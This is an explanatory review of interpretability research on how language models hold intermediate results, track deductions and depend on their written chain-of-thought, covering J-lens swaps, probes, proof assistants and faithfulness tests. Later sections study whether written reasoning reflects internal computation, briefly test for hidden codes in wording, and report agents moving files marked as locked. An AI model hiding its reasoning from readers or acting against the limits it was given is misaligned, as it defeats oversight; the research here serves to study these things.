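Here $V^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the two numbers in $c$, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", while everything outside those two directions stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

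They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each middle step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the alternative became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might also contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The researchers tested this by swapping the vectors for the answers and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the middle step took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

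Nanda considers a similar explanation, using the example of naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model could find a general direction for French things and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities, then add the two to get Paris without ever identifying France as a middle step. Swapping "France" would then change the answer because it changes the direction for French things, but swapping "Paris" in the same layers should work about as well. In the Claude models, swapping the middle step worked considerably better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for them.

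The result was different in Qwen, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, which may be related in this way. The Qwen experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses a middle step on these questions.

Swaps can also change a plan. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had used the planned rhyme to choose that word. Nanda could not reproduce the poetry results in Qwen, perhaps because of an error in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

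### How much of the result lies in the J-space

A model's representation of an intermediate result includes more than its J-lens vector. To estimate the whole representation without using the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts that imply the same thing in different ways and ask different questions about it. To get the vector for China, they averaged the activations on the prompts that imply China and subtracted the average for all the intermediate results. They split this vector into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They did the same for the other intermediate results and repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

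| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the swap |
| --- | --- |
| The J-lens vectors alone | 60% |
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder contains 85 to 90% of the variance, yet swapping it had less than half the effect. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. This suggests that later layers used the swapped remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, and that the answer came from there.

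This is strong evidence that the J-space part matters, although swapping it failed in 39% of cases. Some of the failures may come from errors in the lens, which approximates the directions the model uses. Nanda expects such errors to matter more in interventions than in readouts, because changing an imperfect vector leaves some of the concept in place and adds noise.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Arithmetic allows a more demanding test because several intermediate results have to appear in a particular order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any steps. At the final token, 21 ranked first in the J-lens readout around layer 71, 42 replaced it about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the last few layers.

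The researchers confirmed the order of the steps without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over many problems whose first result was 21, and over others whose first result was some other number, then added the difference between the averages to a single layer. Around layer 71, this changed the answer to the one implied by the other number. It had no effect in much earlier or later layers. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79 and for 49 only near the end. Nanda finds this agreement between two methods particularly convincing, but notes that the researchers sampled only some layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to.

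They also swapped individual values in Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap | Answer it implies | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | The implied answer became more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
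| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost nothing |

The first two rows are the best evidence here that the model calculates with these values. The researchers inserted the same number, 63, in both cases, but the model's answer depended on which intermediate result 63 replaced. If the swap had only pushed the model towards some answer associated with 63, the two answers should have been the same.

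The last row shows that the J-space doesn't contain the whole calculation. The model seems to add 4 and 17 elsewhere and put only the result, 21, in the J-space. It also seems to combine "times" and "2" into "doubled" before using them.

Nanda tried to reproduce the arithmetic results in Qwen and failed, again possibly because of an error or the model's weaker abilities. The evidence for ordered intermediate results in the J-space therefore comes only from Claude models. The spacing of these results across layers fits the limits on how much arithmetic models can do without writing out the steps, since 21 appears so late that few layers remain for further steps.

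### One edit, several questions

The seven-box puzzle showed the need for a test that edits one stored fact and then asks several questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test with prompts that mention France and ask for its capital, language or continent. They replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in the same way each time, and Sonnet 4.5 answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds a question about the currency, which the model answered with the yuan. Anthropic argues that a single edit could have changed no more than one answer if each kind of question drew on its own copy of the country.

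Most other concepts were harder to swap. The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 192 trials in all. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Months fell in between, and the swap rarely worked with animals.

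Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was weak, as it was for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions other than their tokens' J-lens vectors. These number words, like the 4 and 17 in the arithmetic problem, were in the prompt, whereas the model computed 21 and 42. The model may be able to use a number from the prompt without first putting it in the J-space.

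The J-lens is also limited because each of its vectors stands for a single token. For "photosynthesis", it can show only the fragment "phot". To represent longer words, the researchers built a vector for each word from passages in which that word would come next. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, replacing the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the names, "tch" and "beeth", did not have this effect. The whole-word vectors sometimes show the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

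### What still works without the J-space

In a different experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed whatever the J-space contained, without choosing a concept in advance. At every token, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activations' components along them. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt the model's reasoning more than its ability to produce words. They repeated this over a narrow, a medium and a wide range of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

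Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from close to perfect before the removal to near zero with the widest range. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. The model still judged sentiment, recognised acceptable sentences, picked the odd one out, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

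Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. That holds for the multiple-choice questions, many of which test factual knowledge. But performance also fell below Haiku 4.5's on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions the model must answer in its own words. Some trivia questions describe a thing indirectly and so resemble two-hop questions, which might explain the difference.

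Some intermediate results affect the output without passing through the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to track each line's length to know where to break it. But the J-lens showed no lengths during this task, and swapping every length in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, lengths appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

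They also asked the model for only the first letter of the length. It answered "F", and after the swap it answered "S", as in "sixty". The model used the number as an intermediate result but never wrote it. An empty readout therefore doesn't show that a model has no intermediate result. The J-space seems to hold a result when the model has to use it as the prompt specifies, while a well-practised skill can use the same information without the J-space.

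The researchers found the same difference with the language of a passage. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### When text takes over

The removal experiment also included GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Removing the J-space hurt performance much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For example, if it writes "21" after adding 4 and 17, it can read the number back.

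Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because the researchers spared the words that the model was most likely to produce next. That protects "21" when the model is about to write it, but probably not when the model answers directly, since 21 is then unlikely to be among its most likely next tokens. Writing still makes a difference, because it turns an intermediate result into an output, but the experiment doesn't show how well the model would perform if those results were removed too.

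The J-space has little room, which is another reason for a model to write down intermediate results. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Related words shared the space more easily, but mainly because the model represented their common category. Thinking about something else also interferes with unwritten calculation. When the model was told to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the answer appeared near the top of the readout in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits.

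The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, accept that the J-space carries hidden intermediate values. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues point out a key difference from the brain, where activity that loops back on itself can sustain a thought. A transformer has almost no such looping within a forward pass, so a long calculation eventually has to continue through written tokens.

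The J-lens also shows little about how the concepts in a readout are related. A reader can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", since only one is an animal and only one is a number. But a readout of "Ann", "Joe" and "taller" would not show who is taller. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model represents such relations in a way that a list of words cannot capture.

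## Keeping track of what has been deduced

Deduction takes more than a list of relevant concepts. Anyone working through a proof also has to remember which statements they have proved, which they have only assumed, and what they still need to show. Together these make up the deductive state, which has four parts:

- the premises, meaning the facts and rules given at the start;
- the statements derived so far;
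- any temporary assumptions still in force;
- the goal.

*FaithSieve* (2026), a method for checking written mathematical proofs, uses a more compact version with two parts, everything currently available and the current goal.

Suppose A is a fact and there are three rules: A implies B, B implies C, and A and D together imply E. The goal is to prove C. The first rule gives B, and the second then gives C. E does not follow, because nothing establishes D.

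We can still prove that D implies E by temporarily assuming D. A and D together give E, so D implies E, and this conclusion no longer depends on assuming D. Logicians call this last step discharging the assumption. *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims* (2022) describes it as accounting for the assumption so that it no longer counts as assumed.

| Step | Holds outright | Holds only under D | Goal |
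| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A | | C |
| Apply "A implies B" | A, B | | C |
| Apply "B implies C" | A, B, C | | C, reached |
| Take "D implies E" as the new goal and assume D | A, B, C | D | E |
| Apply "A and D imply E" | A, B, C | D, E | E, reached |
| Discharge D | A, B, C, "D implies E" | | "D implies E", reached |

An accurate internal record would contain what each row lists, plus the three rules. The record only grows over the first five rows. The last row is harder for a transformer because D and E must be removed from the record, and a transformer can't overwrite anything in its key-value cache.

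### Probes on artificial school mathematics

In the most detailed attempt to read such a state, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) trained a small model, a 12-layer GPT-2, from scratch on artificial word problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has. Each problem listed the relationships between many quantities in random order, and the answer depended on only some of those quantities. The model wrote out its steps, solved 99% of problems like those in its training, and almost never computed a quantity it didn't need.

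Ye and colleagues trained six probes. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the example above, when the goal is C and the model has just derived B.

| What the probe reads | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Does the answer need this quantity? | Yes for B, no for E |
| Does one quantity depend on another? | C depends on A |
| Has the model already computed it? | Yes for B, no for C |
| What is its value? | B is true |
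| Could the next step compute it? | Yes for C, no for E |
| Is it both needed and ready? | Yes for C |

On most problems, the probes for needed and ready quantities were right about 99% of the time. Before the model wrote its first step, a probe could read which quantities the answer needed. A probe could also read dependencies between quantities irrelevant to the answer, even though those dependencies never appeared in the training solutions.

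The model's mistakes matched errors in these readings. In one set of harder tests, the probe correctly classified at least 90% of all quantities as needed or not. Among the unneeded quantities that the model went on to compute, however, the probe had misclassified at least half as needed. In incorrect solutions, the readiness probe was right about the first wrong quantity in only 57–77% of cases.

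This is good evidence that the model plans, since nothing in the text lists the needed quantities in advance. The evidence about values and finished computations is weaker, because the model had already written them down and the probes might only be reading a copy of that text. The probes are also more powerful than ordinary linear ones because they include a small trained change to the model's input layer, although they did much worse on an untrained network. Ye and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether the model's solution would change.

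### Working forwards and backwards

A proof search can start from the facts or from the goal. Pan and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Brinkmann and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to find paths through trees. The model worked backwards from the goal, one level per layer, so in the example it would go from C to B to A. It used some tokens as working memory for parts of the path. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, who recovered reasoning trees from the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA.

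*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) found signs of the forward method. Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8 to 128 layers on facts and rules like those in the example, with up to 30 statements and chains of up to six steps. At every token of the problem, they used a linear probe that needed no training of its own to test whether the statement there was provable. The probe was more accurate in deeper models. On chains of up to six steps, the deeper models did about as well answering directly as with a chain-of-thought, but they still needed the written steps for longer chains.

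This is the closest anyone seems to have come to finding a set of proved statements inside a transformer. However, unlike an ordinary chatbot, the models received input that marked which tokens were facts, conditions and conclusions, and every token in the problem could attend to every other, including later ones. In a chatbot, if the rule "B implies C" comes before the fact A, the rule's tokens can't attend to that fact. Vompa and Tammet describe their findings as interpretations and note that a model may learn more than one algorithm.

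In models trained on ordinary text, there is evidence that activations mark statements as true or false in context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied directions in the activations that predict whether a sentence is true. Shifting a premise along such a direction also shifted a related hypothesis. But context that should have made no difference often changed the predicted truth value too, so the activations are not a reliable record of what follows from the premises.

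### Circuits for logic

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on logic problems that they had to answer without writing out steps. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C, which is true. Hong and colleagues had earlier identified attention heads in Mistral and Gemma that find the relevant rule, move information, process facts and choose the answer, but only for simple chains of implications.

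Chen and colleagues covered 11 kinds of logical rule. They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with averages. The facts mattered most in early layers, the definition of C in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the definition came before the facts in the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the most important heads cut accuracy from 95% to 53%, close to guessing. Disabling other heads at random did not reduce accuracy. The results were less clear in Llama, which was not much better than guessing before any heads were disabled, and in Mistral, where disabling random heads also reduced accuracy.

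On harder problems, patching the premises in late layers still affected the answer. The models seem to go back to the premises, much as the models in the box puzzles looked up a stored fact when a question required it. Some of the problems needed an intermediate result, but the experiments provide more evidence about access to the premises than about how the models stored that result.

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied how five models with up to 30 billion parameters write out deductions. At each step, the model had to choose a premise, decide whether it needed another, and choose a rule. Nguyen and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that called for different choices, then patched attention heads from one run into the other. Patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the original preference for a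 premise or rule, and roughly 60–85% of the preference about whether to stop adding premises. Disabling the main heads for all three choices reduced the share of correct steps almost to zero, although the models could still write in the right format.

In the main format, however, the model writes the set of proved statements before each step, for example "KB = {A, B}", so the heads can choose from a list in the text. When the researchers changed a fact, they changed it in both the problem and this list, so the experiment does not show which one the model used. The study explains how a model takes the next step from a written state, but does not show whether the model holds the same state internally.

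### Signals that a solution is going wrong

Activations can also carry information about whether reasoning will succeed. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Three papers from 2026 compared a probe with a program that was given only text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues) probed models at the end of their first written step on mathematics problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* probed Ouro, a looped model, 48 tokens into answers that had not yet stated a result. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues) probed Qwen3 reasoning models at the end of a long chain-of-thought, before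 the final answer.

| Study | Model | Probe on activations | Program that saw only text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Ouro | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The activations do contain an early signal, but the probe's advantage over a program that reads the text depends on how good that program is. The programs in the first two rows mostly counted words. When a fine-tuned language model read Ouro's text instead, it predicted success across questions about as well as the probe did. Subhnil and colleagues used features such as how often the text backtracks, and the probe did only slightly better.

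Some of the signal may also reflect how hard the problem is. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In three of four models, the wrong solutions clearly got higher error scores, but each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not show this difference.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) studies intermediate answers, which are closer to individual steps. In another distilled DeepSeek model, a probe could predict several paragraphs in advance whether the next intermediate answer would be correct, and its predictions improved as the model got closer to writing that answer.

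Finding the step that ruins a solution is harder. Subhnil and colleagues restarted each failed solution from many points and looked for the step after which the model almost never recovered. No single probe located this step better than a rule that picked a late step based on the length of the text. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained for this purpose failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. The step also need not be an invalid inference, since a model can recover from a false statement or follow a valid but hopeless approach.

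We also don't know whether models use the signal. Yuan and colleagues tried to correct wrong solutions by removing the error direction or by inserting activations from correct solutions, and concluded that the signal doesn't cause the errors. That conclusion seems too strong. Inserting whole activations often made the output incoherent, so its failure to correct the solutions is weak evidence about the signal itself. Removing the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in one test, though the test included very few problems.

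### When a premise goes away

If someone withdraws A from the example, B and C lose their support. But if the example also included a fact F and a rule that F implies C, C would still hold, even though its original derivation would no longer work. A list of proved statements is not enough to determine which ones still hold. The reasoner needs either a record of what supports each statement or a new derivation from the remaining premises.

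Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how ten open models answer after a fact they were given is withdrawn. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models chose correctly every time. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate did and the answer should have stayed the same. Writing a brief reason first raised the second figure to 74.5%.

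The models seem to drop a conclusion along with its support rather than derive the answer again from the remaining evidence. Telling them to review that evidence helped only slightly. Fine-tuning helped a lot on the task used for training but much less on others, so the models may have learned how to respond to that kind of task. Park and colleagues also blocked attention to the original evidence or the earlier answer, but the effects varied between tasks, so the mechanism remains unclear.

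When a premise changed, the small models in *DeltaLogic* (2026) sometimes kept their outdated answer or wrongly expressed uncertainty. An earlier test, *Belief Revision* (2024), added premises instead of removing them. Both studies looked only at the models' answers.

Discharging an assumption poses a similar problem. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes a conventional reasoning program that deletes everything it derived under an assumption once it has moved the result out of the assumption's scope. In a language model, an assumption D and a statement E derived from it stay in the context after the model discharges D, and attention can still reach them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models' written proofs, using a language where a rule fails if it uses a statement that is no longer available. To test the internal state, an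 experimenter would have to find activations that mark E as depending on D, then change them and see whether the model uses E after discharging D. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### What a proof assistant stores

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. *ProofAug* (2025) describes its state as containing everything the program needs to continue the proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the state after deriving B in the example looks like this:

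```
a  : A
h₁ : A → B
h₂ : B → C
h₃ : A ∧ D → E
b  : B
⊢ C
```

Each line above the last names a statement the proof can use, and the last line is the goal. When the goal is "D implies E", the command `intro d` adds D to the list and changes the goal to E. Once the proof of E is complete, D is no longer available, and any later line that uses `d` causes an error. If someone deletes A from the premises, the line that derived B fails when Lean checks the proof again.

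Researchers have found only parts of such a record in language models.

| Part of the state | In Lean | Inside language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | Named entries | Patching and disabling heads show that several open models retrieve them |
| Derived statements | Named entries | Probes find them in small, specially trained models; larger models have an unreliable mark for truth |
| Goal | Stored | It affects late layers, and a small model's activations encode what it requires |
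| What can follow next | Not stored | Probes find it in a small model; larger models have heads that choose the next step from written text |
| What each statement depends on | Recoverable from the proof | Probes find dependencies in a small model; experiments with withdrawn premises have not revealed the mechanism in larger ones |
| Assumptions in force and their discharge | Tracked by scope | Apparently untested |

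The studies of long chains-of-thought looked for signs of success or failure, not for the set of statements the model had proved. No one has tested whether a reasoning model keeps such a set internally.

An AI system can write a Lean proof without keeping an internal record of what it has deduced. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its premises, regardless of how the model produced the proof. For the goal C, the complete proof can be as short as `h₂ (h₁ a)`. A model could write this by deriving B and then C, by working backwards from C, by recalling a similar proof from its training, or by trying combinations until one passed.

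Many systems, including several that *ProofAug* compares, also copy the proof assistant's current state into the model's prompt before each step. The model can then read the available statements and the goal from the prompt, so even a long, correct proof doesn't show that the model kept track of them itself.

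## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model can read its own written steps just as it reads a proof assistant's state in the prompt. In the cups puzzle, writing "1" after the second swap lets the model use all its layers to work out the third. The 1 also stays in the context, so the model can look it up if someone asks about the second swap ten messages later. A written step may not help in either way if the model would have given the same answer without it.

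### A network that reads its own last line

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied these steps in a small GPT-2-like model. They trained it to track five objects through a list of rearrangements by writing out the new order after each one. The task used only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. To check that the model used the orders it had written, they trained it on lists with only one type of rearrangement, such as those that move exactly three objects, and tested it on mixed lists. It still gave the right orders, whereas a shortcut based on patterns in the training lists would probably have failed.

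Patching showed that each new arrangement depended mainly on the arrangement the model had just written and the next rearrangement in the list. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of the two, and 60 of them lead to any given result. The researchers found that 90% of the neurons in the last layer's MLP were each active mainly on combinations that lead to one particular result. This amounts to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the next input. Here the neurons implement the rule, and the current state is the arrangement the model has just written in the text.

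The model's answer depended on the latest arrangement it had written. Falsifying that arrangement reduced accuracy to 1.7%, but falsifying older ones made almost no difference. The same rearrangement never takes two different arrangements to the same result, so a model that starts from a false one is bound to be wrong. After training on examples with such errors, the model was right 89.6% of the time. A probe could then read the true previous arrangement from the activations, even though the text stated a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model recovered it from the activations at the previous step.

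Training on examples with missing steps had a similar effect. At a single token, a probe could decode the next three arrangements, with the later ones appearing in deeper layers.

The learned algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues call robust, was robust only to the kinds of disruption included in training. The model had trained on lists of up to 20 rearrangements, and its accuracy fell on longer ones, from 99% at 20 to 53% at 23 and zero at 30.

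### Moving files that may be locked

Mouseli and Moayedi separated the two uses of written steps in models with general training. In their task, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B manages three log files and a report through a simple command line. It has to archive every unlocked log file, leave locked files alone and finish with the report locked. The first message lists the locked files. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether it is now locked. The model can work this out from the messages and commands, which all stay in the prompt, or use one of its eight turns to check.

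The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier replies stayed in the prompt. The table shows how often the model's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

| Before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
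| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Everything, including the reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when the program deleted the reasoning before the next turn. Retaining it lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The model also completed the whole task in 76% of episodes instead of 44%, so it did not simply become more cautious. Retention helped more in the longer episodes with seven toggles, lowering the rate by 2.8 points.

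Notes from earlier reasoning also helped when the model did not reason before its next command. In 400 saved decisions per model, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the drop came from taking fewer actions, including safe ones. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved log files 24 times with the notes, compared with 67 times when it reasoned afresh without them.

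Notes are probably more useful than the experiment suggests, because the prompt always contained everything needed to work out the locks again. An agent that had lost its earlier messages would have to rely on its notes.

### When a note goes out of date

Written notes can also lead a model to act on outdated information. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 cases per model in which the model had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked, then compared its next command with and without an announcement that the lock had just toggled. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 cases without the announcement and in 31 with it, even though the file was now locked. When they removed the notes, it moved the newly locked file in only 10 cases. With reasoning, the announcement reduced moves from 52 to 21.

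In all 21 remaining errors, the background job had already toggled the same file once or twice, and the model seems to have confused the events. Adding a label such as "Event after command 4" to every announcement halved these errors in a new run, from 26 to 13.

### Replacing the reasoning

The benefit of reasoning might come from a longer prompt or from a correct statement of which files are locked. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied only the text just before the command. The percentages are again the share of attempts aimed at locked files.

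| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The result with dots rules out the explanation that any extra tokens would help. More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B often moved files that the table listed as locked. It also checked far less, 18 times instead of 155, and made so many more attempts that total violations rose from 21 to 32.

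So the reasoning must do more than establish the state, and it seems to also connect the state to the rule about what the model may do. In the original episodes without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that was last stated to be "locked" and had not been toggled since, so the model could have avoided them without tracking any change.

### Giving the model the wrong reasoning

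Mouseli and Moayedi tested most directly whether the answer depends on the written steps, by swapping the reasoning a model wrote for paired prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Switching the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

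The researchers repeated the swap with files whose lock had toggled once. Qwen3-8B again followed the supplied reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7. Its own reasoning in these cases had led it to avoid moving the file whether or not it was locked, so the supplied reasoning probably favored much the same action.

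A smaller edit, which reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, changed the decision to move the file in just one pair. The model seems to follow the plan in the text. In one edited example, the text said "unlocked (don't touch)", and Qwen3.5-9B left the file alone. An experimenter who tried only the smaller edit might have concluded that the text didn't affect the decision.

### Asking the model what it believes

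When a model writes no reasoning, an observer could still ask it whether a file is locked, or probe its activations. Mouseli and Moayedi scored models' answers with the AUROC, the measure used earlier for error probes. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files that had not been toggled since their state was last given. On files whose state had been changed by an odd number of toggles, it scored 0.28, well below chance, because it tended to repeat the old state. Reasoning before answering raised this score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on the changed files with or without reasoning.

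Probes had a similar problem. Overall, probes of Qwen3-8B's activations were 79% accurate, compared with 77% for a simple program that used word frequencies in the transcript.

Even a correct reading may be a poor guide to the model's next action. Patching showed that Qwen3-8B's answer about whether a file was locked depended mostly on activations at the question's tokens, while its command depended more on activations elsewhere in the history. In another test, a probe at the final token detected whether the file was locked almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But patching along the probe's direction produced at most 2% of the difference between the model's answers for locked and unlocked files. A different direction, the average difference in activations between matched prompts with locked and unlocked files, reproduced nearly the whole effect of patching that token.

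### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Many tests of whether an answer depends on the text go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked a model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight sets and edited its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.
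- They had another model reword the beginning and let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole text with dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

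For the first two edits, the researchers calculated a score from how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they made the edit. A score of zero means the answer never changed.

| Question set | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
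| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model's answer can depend on the written steps even when they do not improve it. On LogiQA, the steps barely raised accuracy but often changed the answer. On ARC Easy, the model could usually answer correctly without them, so there was little for them to change.

Rewording the steps left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, although some newer models do benefit from filler. Larger models generally depended less on the written steps. On seven of the eight question sets, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on sums, models depended less on the steps as the models got larger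 and as the sums got easier.

Lanham and colleagues treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness. They could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could not confirm that any of the written reasoning was faithful to it.

### Planted errors in newer models

Larger recent models usually reach the right answer despite an error planted in the written steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem, with or without a mistake, and had them finish it. An arithmetic error reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3B by 58 percentage points and Gemma 3 4B by 56. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Irrelevant extra steps had little effect on most models.

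The models handled errors differently. When a supplied solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. Another supplied solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large proposed to review the solution for mistakes and also used 33, but did not identify which number was wrong.

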